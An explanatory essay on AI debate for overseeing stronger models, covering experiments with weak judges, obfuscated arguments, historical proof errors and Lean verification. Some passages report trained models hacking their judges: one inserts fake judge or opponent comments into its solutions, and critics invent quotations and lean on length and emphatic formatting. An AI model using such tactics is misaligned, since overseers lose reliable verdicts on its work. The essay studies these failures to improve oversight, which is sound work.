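Answer keys can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe their own earlier experiment, in which the judge seemed to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, against 30% without one. They traced this to faulty tests and task descriptions. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but only programs that gave nine passed the test. Programs that followed the instructions failed, and the judge's approval of them counted as a mistake.

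### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge couldn't. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. After reading the debates, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

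*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model by having it debate itself and rewarding the arguments that won. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with these debaters than with debaters without this training. Training a single adviser to be more persuasive produced no such gain.

The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little, though. The judge was about 77% accurate after a debate, and almost as accurate when each side wrote its case without seeing the other's. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit when they did.

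The judge in these debates was limited mainly by its lack of access to the text, and less by its ability. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the passage, and software marked the quotations that matched it. If the answer depends on whether a character left the house, one verified sentence can settle it, so the judge seldom reaches the verifiable-flaw ceiling. It may still reach it when a quotation is genuine but misleading out of context. Obfuscation is also unlikely, because the honest debater can search the whole passage and the dishonest one has no long chain of subclaims in which to hide an error.

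Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit came from fetching evidence. That wouldn't help our engineer, who already has the processor manual.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed this difference by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A proposer model writes a solution, and a critic model agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. Both argue their positions, then a weaker model from the same family judges the solution. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

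They compared this with one-sided advice, in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic challenges it. Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

The table gives the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post on the same research. The last column shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

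| Debaters / judge | Task | Score with one-sided advice | Score with debate | Judge did its own checking, advice → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
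| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the differences in the last two aren't. In the post, Elasky and colleagues say debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. The threshold doesn't depend only on how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

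The paper names two more specific conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and both failed in the last two, so these five pairs can't show which one matters more.

The first condition also means a judge can be too good to benefit from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the third row with the 122B model, debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3, because the new judge did much better than the original without a critic and about the same with one.

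### Where the remaining errors came from

In Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss debates, the critic objected to about 47% of the wrong programs. The judge rejected about 60% of them when it saw only the program, and 58% after a debate. The critic thus seems to have been worse than the judge at recognizing wrong programs, so debate could hardly have helped, however well the judge assessed the critic's objections.

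For the larger Qwen pair, the judge rejected about 36% of wrong programs without a critic and 67% after hearing one. The critic objected to 73%, so the verdicts reflected most of what the critic knew. In the Gemini debates, the critic and the judge each endorsed a wrong answer 8.3% of the time. The remaining errors in these pairs probably come mostly from flaws that the critic missed, rather than from the verifiable-flaw ceiling or obfuscated arguments.

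In some cases, the judge also rejected a correct objection. In one gpt-oss debate, a three-line program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misreported the program's output. The program has no special case for 0, but the judge replied that it does and that it prints 1, and gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

This resembles the verifiable-flaw ceiling, but the judge should easily have been able to follow three lines of code, so a better prompt might fix the problem without any new knowledge. One could test this by showing the judge only the program and its input and asking what the program prints.

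Even the judges that did check may have relied heavily on the critic. In the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". Some of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. The figures for checking are also less reassuring than they look, because they cover only correct verdicts and come from an AI reviewer whose work no person checked.

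The post also tests mathematics problems, where debate's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after one-sided advice, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. The critic offset the harm from the proposer's advocacy but did not improve on the judge reading the solution alone.

None of these debates could have revealed an obfuscated argument, because both models argued for what they believed. A reader of the post objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

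### Choosing the most convincing of many answers

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the pressure that training puts on a judge, without training anything:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiments, reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is right.
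3. A program draws several solutions and keeps the one with the highest probability. Drawing more solutions puts more pressure on the judge. The program can choose the most damaging critiques in the same way.

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an easier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. This is judge hacking, although no model had learned to do it. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

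Adding a critic countered the hacking on the programming and Lean questions. A rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference overall, but with so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Two of the programming questions show that individual failures are hard to classify. In the first, a token moves at random between connected points, painting each one it reaches. The program must calculate the average number of moves needed to paint them all. The proposed formula was a guess that fitted the example in the problem. For a central point connected to two others, it gives 6. One critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4 and called the formula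 wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct average is 5. The first move paints one of the two points. Each attempt to reach the other point then takes the token two moves and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The second critique had found an input on which the formula fails, but its own calculation was wrong too. The judge reached the right verdict without confirming the flaw, so the fact that a judge accepts a true objection doesn't show that the judge understood it. This judge had to answer in one word without reasoning. When Arcadia Alignment let it reason, debate worked about as well as before.

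In the second question, the program looks for the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine. Its search method assumes that the cost falls steadily and then rises, but the cost can jump up and down because machines come in whole numbers. The strongest critique points this out and works through two inputs in search of a failure. The program gives the right result on both, so the critique ends by saying that the program could fail on a larger input.

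If the critic understood why the search fails, a more expert judge could have accepted the objection without an example, and this would be a case of the ceiling. But the critic's instructions forbade it to concede, so it would also have named suspicious steps in a correct program. It's impossible to tell from the transcript whether it had located the error or was guessing. One could test this by asking the same model about correct and incorrect programs, without requiring it to object, and checking whether it singles out the search method only when the method causes a failure.

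### Training against a fixed judge

Training can develop new arguments, unlike selection, which can only find those a model already produces occasionally. The most direct test of debate training in August 2026 came from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself.

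In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge ruled on it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts. Neither version used the correct answers for training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
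| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. That figure is rough, partly because there was only one training run with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held steady after its peak with debate. In the baseline, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, so nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key.

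The baseline model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent in its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These failures came from the judge's limits, but they don't demonstrate the verifiable-flaw ceiling because, as in Wen and colleagues' study, there was no critic.

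Kenton and colleagues also tried having the proposer write short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. They suspect the format interfered with the mathematics. Even so, the result suggests that small steps alone don't make a weak judge reliable.

### The critic hacks the judge too

In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed during training unless they limited the critic's visible output. The main experiments capped this output at 50 to 150 words. The critic still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Telling it to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned.

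Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training. False objections do little harm if correct solutions survive them more often than wrong ones do. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, so the word limit that prevents judge hacking may also lower the verifiable-flaw ceiling.

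Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic now routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer answer the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge. The judge again had trouble telling a false objection from a true one, even when it could have looked up the supposed quotation.

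Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work in which accuracy and judge hacking rose together. The experimenters trained debaters based on Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the experimenters restricted how much it could reason.

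The two results are compatible because, as Arcadia Alignment notes, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correctness. But further training of the critic may close this gap.

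The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from optimizing it, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. A likely explanation is that a proposer in a long training run learns to get past a fixed critic just as it learns to get past a fixed judge. Choosing among 50 ready-made solutions may not apply enough optimization pressure for this effect to appear.

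### A critic that knows but cannot convince

An additional experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to measuring the ceiling. They kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

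So the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions more easily than to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first verdict too rarely, either of which would be a limit of the judge.

But the critic only had to say that a solution was wrong, not where the error was. If it recognised wrong answers from an overall impression, it would have had nothing specific to show the judge. Asking the first critic to name the first incorrect step, and having a mathematician check its reply, would distinguish between these explanations.

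The task made the judge even harder to convince, because the judge ruled on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution can contain a real error and still end with the right number, so a judge that accepts the critic's point may have to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict.

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues did not reward the proposer for hiding errors from the critic. In some runs they instructed it to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problems was an easier way to win.

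### Prover-estimator debate in practice

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent states probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. They used QuALITY questions and small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaf claims.

According to their abstract, the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, but their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward stayed around or below zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities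 close to 50% throughout.

Training barely changed the prover, so the prover didn't learn to exploit anything and training didn't reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. The judge may have contributed to this, since Guan and Hou found the rewards noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Hidden flaws are an unlikely cause, because the debates were shallow and nobody had planted any flaws in them.

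Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models, but they also list model size and computing power among the likely causes. Their eight-billion-parameter version did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days, but that is still a small model and a short run.

Guan and Hou also trained their estimator directly on the larger models' rulings about subclaims, whereas the estimator in the theorem receives the opposite of the prover's reward. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol is hard to get working, and leaves open whether it would resist obfuscation once it worked. They recommend first making the rulings consistent and the decompositions coherent, and only then testing with deliberately hidden flaws.

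### Measuring each failure separately

Researchers could get much more from this design by recording what the critic knows before it tries to persuade anyone. For each solution, they could take three measurements:

1. Ask the critic privately whether the solution is wrong, and reward it for being right.
2. Ask it where the error is, and compare its reply with the known location. For code, the researchers can insert a bug themselves, as McAleese and colleagues did.
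3. Show the judge an accurate description of the error. Separately, show it an equally confident false objection to a correct solution, and compare how often it accepts each.

Suppose the critic recognises that 80 of 100 flawed programs are flawed and locates the error in 75, but the judge accepts true and false objections equally often. Then the programs are above the judge's verifiable-flaw ceiling. If the critic recognises 80 but locates the error in only 5, and the judge reliably tells true objections from false ones, the problem is that the critic isn't locating the errors. Elasky and colleagues recorded the critic's opinion before the debate, and Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to give one, so both studies measured something like how often the critic recognises flawed programs. Neither systematically measured how often it locates the error.

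Even a large gap between recognising and locating errors wouldn't prove that anyone had obfuscated them, because ordinary mistakes can be hard to find too. To test obfuscation, researchers would have to reward a proposer for solutions that the critic recognises as wrong but whose errors it can't locate. They could then give the critic more time, or give the solution to a stronger model, and measure how much more searching it takes to find the error.

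To check for failures of training, researchers can freeze one player and keep training the other. If the second player soon starts winning much more often, the two hadn't reached an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check, matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, which suggests that the players had mostly stopped improving. An opponent trained from scratch might still have found a way to beat them.

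## Errors in mathematical proofs as real cases

Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. These cases let us look for the two failures outside the laboratory, among expert judges who had plenty of time. We can't use them to estimate how often either failure would occur in AI oversight, because nobody was training a model on the verdicts and few of the mathematicians meant to deceive anyone. We also can't use them to estimate how often published proofs are wrong. Gwern writes in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* that little beyond anecdote exists on that question, and the anecdotes only cover errors that somebody eventually found.

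### Errors that nobody suspected

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removes such a region, colours the smaller map, and puts the region back. If its neighbours use all four colours, he frees one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needs two swaps. Each is safe by itself, but the first can break the barrier that made the second safe. Heawood drew a map on which doing both gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

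Anyone can check Heawood's map with four pencils, so the verifiable-flaw ceiling played no part. Kempe's proof wasn't an obfuscated argument either, because that requires an opponent who knows the conclusion is false. Kempe's conclusion was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. For eleven years, the critics didn't know there was an error to find.

Sometimes the conclusion is false too. Cook's *Proofs of false statements* mentions a statement by Kurt Gödel that was wrong but went unchallenged for over 30 years. In the early 1930s Gödel showed how to decide whether formulas of a certain form can be true, and added that the same method works if the formulas contain an equals sign. In the 1960s Stål Aanderaa showed that the proof doesn't carry over to that case, and in the 1980s Warren Goldfarb showed that the claim itself is false. Between those two results,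 logicians knew that the argument had failed but not whether its conclusion was true, which is the reverse of an obfuscated argument.

The error in the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate is a recent example from the field itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, with finding and fixing it. The footnote that reports the error mentions no earlier suspicion, so this looks like another flaw that nobody knew about. The flaw was in the definition of stability, and a reader who checks a proof one deduction at a time can easily take a definition for granted.

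### A falsehood whose flaw stayed hidden

Gwern also quotes an example that comes closer to obfuscation. In the seventeenth century Marin Mersenne believed that $2^{67}-1$ is prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't, by a method that gives no factors. Frank Nelson Cole published the factors in 1903:

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

For 27 years, mathematicians knew that the number had factors but not what they were. This is a smaller version of the RSA-2048 example. Anyone could confirm Cole's answer with one multiplication.

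Still, nobody was misled during those 27 years, because experts could check Lucas's method for themselves. The case therefore shows only that people can know a claim is false long before they can locate the problem.

### An objection that most people cannot check

The dispute over the abc conjecture is the closest case to the verifiable-flaw ceiling. The conjecture concerns sums $a+b=c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It implies that $c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. One exception is $3+125=128$, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30.

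In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture based on his own theory, which fills hundreds of pages. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed it with him in Kyoto in March 2018, then wrote a report called *Why abc is still a conjecture*. They located the problem in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. The corollary is an inequality that compares sizes across several copies of the same mathematical structure. Scholze and Stix argued that one can treat the copies as the same object, and that making the scaling factors between them consistent leaves the inequality too weak to prove anything about abc.

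Mochizuki replied that this simplification was their mistake. He said the copies have to stay distinct because the argument depends on the relations between them, so Scholze and Stix had refuted a different theory. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021.

Neither side has conceded. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and that hardly any expert still wants to comment. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto who finds many of the theory's concepts useful, describes the problem as partly social. He is organizing an international research year on the wider subject for 2027 and 2028.

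If Scholze and Stix are right, they have done everything we can ask of a critic by naming one step and explaining what is wrong with it, yet Mochizuki still rejects the objection. Most other mathematicians side with them, but few have studied the theory enough to confirm the flaw themselves, so many are probably relying on the critics' reputations. If Mochizuki is right, those mathematicians have accepted a false objection. An outsider sees the same evidence either way, and so is in much the same position as the engineer who had to rule on the memory-ordering bug.

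Narrowing the dispute didn't help the outsiders much. It was narrowed from hundreds of pages to one corollary, and then to whether certain copies can be treated as the same. But answering that question takes the same expertise they lacked at the start.

### Experts judging an AI's proofs

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they knew but had not released. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, produced candidate solutions to six of them. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to judge these solutions and reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the judges disagreed only on Problem 8.

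Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry, the subject of the problem, first called the solution correct. Then a mathematician at Google expressed doubts, and the team asked for more opinions. Five of seven experts rated it correct, and the other two, one of them a specialist, considered it incomplete. The weakest part was a step that smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along its edges.

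Feng and colleagues say that none of the seven experts claimed there was an error, so this split does not show experts failing to confirm a real flaw. Most of them found parts of the argument sketchy, and they disagreed over whether it was "publishable after minor revisions". The objection was that the proof left out too much detail, which a judge can confirm by reading it. The verdicts leave open whether the missing details would work out.

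The verdict is also weaker because Google DeepMind chose the experts, some of whom had ties to Google. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the sequel to *First Proof*, explains that the organizers didn't grade this first batch.

Problem 7 is more informative about hidden errors. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on two base models, and only one of the two proofs was correct. The wrong proof relies on the Euler characteristic, which for a shape made of finitely many pieces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, and so on in higher dimensions. If a symmetry swaps all the pieces in pairs, each of these numbers is even, and so is the total. The proof used this conclusion without showing that the space was finite in the required sense, and the counting argument can fail if it isn't.

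Human experts could state this error in a sentence, but the AI checks had not stopped it. An automated reviewer had rated the proof fixable, and the system revised it without human help and submitted it. Problem 7 had also taken far more computation than the others, partly because Aletheia needed more attempts to pass its own verifier. A system that keeps trying until a checker approves is more likely to end up with an error that the checker can't detect, although the correct proof went through a similar process.

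*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses the wrong proof to test an AI checker built on GPT-5.4. It calls the error "highly concealed" and reports that GPT-5.4 has trouble formulating a precise disproof, because counterexamples are hard to find online and absent from the model's knowledge. The checker could also easily object to the proof's assumption that certain groups are linear instead of finding the intended error. That assumption is false in general, but specialists take it for granted in this problem. The researchers therefore added it to the text and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

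The difficulty here was mostly the critic's, since the human judges could understand the flaw once someone had stated it, so the case is more like obfuscation than like the verifiable-flaw ceiling. But Aletheia had no incentive to hide the error, and a model that can't state a disproof may also fail to detect that the proof is wrong.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians can avoid much of this by writing a proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it. An author therefore can't hide one false step among a million true ones, and no judge has to decide whether an objection to a step is valid. However, somebody has to write out the complete argument, as in doubly-efficient debate.

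A Lean proof of Corollary 3.12 would largely settle the abc dispute in Mochizuki's favour, because he would have to define exactly which copies are equal and which are only similar. A failed attempt would settle less, because he could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory, as he already says of Scholze and Stix.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. One is about games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other, though they may share an entangled quantum state. OpenAI's model proved that if the players can't be certain of winning one game, their chance of winning all of $n$ independent copies shrinks exponentially with $n$. Henry Yuen had proved a slower decline in 2016.

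Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but said that this gave him no understanding of it. The manuscript had pages of routine setup, and the crucial step appeared deep in the paper without comment. He wrote that papers like this normally make him suspect that the authors are hiding something. If the theorem is right, that suspicion would have misled an honest critic, which is one reason a judge can't rely on style to recognise an obfuscated argument.

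Other researchers have since built on the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 minus the players' best chance of winning one game. *Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Weisstein) states OpenAI's bound with a rate of decline that depends on $\varepsilon^{13}$. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) reports that Song improved this to $\varepsilon^3$, and gives a different proof of the better bound. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\varepsilon^{13}$ is one ten-trillionth and $\varepsilon^3$ is one thousandth. A second proof by a different method supports the theorem independently of OpenAI's Lean code.

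The printed proof and the Lean proof are separate texts. According to OpenAI, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument. If the manuscript states a condition the wrong way round, Lean won't detect the error, because its kernel checks only the code. A reader who learns the proof from the manuscript would learn something false, even though the theorem is true.

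### What Lean leaves to people

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, lists what a reader still has to check. The code may add an axiom of its own, which amounts to assuming something instead of proving it. It may contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Software can find both, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten proofs contain no such skipped steps.

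The remaining check is whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so $3-5+5$ equals 5. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about the wrong quantity. An impossible assumption is worse. If a statement begins "for every prime divisible by four", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such prime exists.

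This check is much shorter than reading the proofs. For OpenAI's ten results, noze counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. But the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a subtly wrong definition. If a critic points out such a definition and the reader can't tell whether the critic is right, the verifiable-flaw ceiling now applies to the statement instead of the proof. At the time of the release, only AI agents had reviewed the formal versions.

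Problems are sometimes mistranslated into Lean. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind library of open problems written in Lean, includes an invitation to report and correct such errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examined 225 formal statements that its tests had flagged as suspect. Two AI judges independently compared each statement with the original problem, and both judged 187 unfaithful. Because these statements were already suspect, the figure isn't an error rate for Lean statements in general.

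Both judges called another 17 statements faithful. The researchers then told them that the original problem had only one answer while the Lean version accepted two, and asked why they considered the Lean version faithful. Both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. The message gave them a real reason to change their minds, but it was also a leading question. To find out whether the judges had understood the flaw, the researchers would have had to send the same message about correct statements.

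OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 raised these problems on a larger scale. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. By mid-November, three papers without one had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, so roughly 400 had none. Three retractions out of 400 is a small share, but it counts only errors found in about five weeks.

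The manuscripts with Lean code could still contain errors. According to Xena, Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let the kernel accept an invalid proof, and AI-written code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run those tests systematically. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

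A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, received more thorough checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released it in November as 17 million lines of Lean, written with the help of the AI model Claude. Within about a day, two organizations that support Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checkers, including two formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

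Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and experts have been stating it since 1859. By contrast, a claim such as "this change never corrupts data" has no agreed formal statement, so someone would first have to decide what counts as corruption and which processors and library versions the claim covers.

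## Whether the failures share a cause, and which remedies carry over

If the two failures share a cause, a remedy aimed at that cause should help with both. If they don't, hiring expert judges will do little about obfuscated arguments, and better search won't overcome the verifiable-flaw ceiling.

### Knowledge without a short argument

The case for a single cause starts from Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis that a model can reach an answer in broadly two ways. It can reason step by step, as in a calculation or a proof, or it can extrapolate from a pattern that held across many examples in its data. Debate checks an answer by going through the steps behind it, so it suits calculations and proofs but helps much less with answers extrapolated from patterns.

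Experts are often right about things they can't justify to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano attribute this to concepts that the layperson lacks and that keep the expert's argument short. Without those concepts, the same argument may become enormous. The expert may trust the concepts because they have worked before, without having derived them from simpler principles.

They connect the problem to what Christiano calls inaccessible information. Roughly, this is knowledge that we can't check directly, though a model uses it to make predictions we can check. For example, we can find out whether a model correctly predicts which pull requests a company will undo within a year. If its predictions are correct, it has probably learned something about what makes code fragile. But if we ask it why a given change is fragile, we can't tell an honest answer from one that only sounds plausible,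 and training rewards both.

Both failures can arise from knowledge that a model has learned from experience. Suppose the reviewing model has learned to recognise a bad pattern in two particular lines. It can point to them, but its only evidence that they are flawed is a track record that the engineer can't confirm, so this flaw is above the ceiling. Now suppose its experience is about the change as a whole, so it can detect that "this change never corrupts data" is false, but not which part of the claim is false. The coding model can then split the claim in a way that makes this experience useless for finding the false part.

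The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and the owner watches through a camera. Someone could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI might know this, but the owner can only reward answers that fit what the camera shows.

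A 2022 post, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, quotes ARC's argument that explaining can take much more compute than predicting. (IDA is a relative of debate, described later in this section.) ARC's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute.

On this view, both failures have the same cause. The short version of the explanation uses concepts the judge doesn't have, and the long version is too big for the debaters to search.

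### The objection that the judge can't confirm

Another, more direct argument for a single cause is that an obfuscated argument succeeds only if the judge can't confirm some true statement. The reviewing model can correctly report that the claim is false. It may also be able to report that the coding model arranged the argument to hide the flaw. If the judge could confirm either statement, nobody would have to find the false leaf claim.

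The RSA-2048 example fits this account, because the judge can confirm that the number is composite without seeing its factors. So a capable judge can sometimes reject an obfuscated argument even when its flaw stays hidden.

But this doesn't show that obfuscation is just a special case of the ceiling. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why the honest debater may fail to convince the judge that a search would have found any flaw. The claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it is true but be unable to explain why to the judge. A better judge helps only in the third case. If an argument is too big for anyone to search, even an ideal judge can learn very little from a failed search.

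The judge would also have to confirm a very different sort of statement. The memory-ordering objection concerns two named lines, so the engineer can ask a specialist about them or run a test designed to provoke the fault. "This argument hides a flaw" concerns 1,024 statements and doesn't identify a particular one to test. To tell whether such a report is true, the judge might need the reviewing model's own intuition about code, and a judge with that could have assessed the pull request without help.

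### Finding a flaw and recognising one

The case for two causes is that the failures differ once somebody finds the flaw. If the honest debater produces a factor of RSA-2048, the judge can confirm it with one division, so the only difficulty was the search. With the memory-ordering bug, the judge has trouble confirming the flaw even after the critic has found it, so giving the critic more computing power doesn't help.

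The proposed common cause can't explain every case, because each failure can also occur without any knowledge learned from data. The reviewing model that reports the memory-ordering bug has an explicit argument from the processor manual that a specialist could follow, but the engineer isn't a specialist. In the RSA example, the honest debater knows from a proof that the number is composite, but still can't say which half of the opponent's claim is false.

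It does explain why some cases are hard to fix. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who defends a rule of thumb that, for a certain type of physics problem, arguments about energy work better than arguments about forces. The other debater denies it. In principle, the first debater can split the claim into how well the rule worked on the first half of its training data and how well it worked on the second. The opponent challenges one half, and they keep splitting until they reach a single example that the judge can check.

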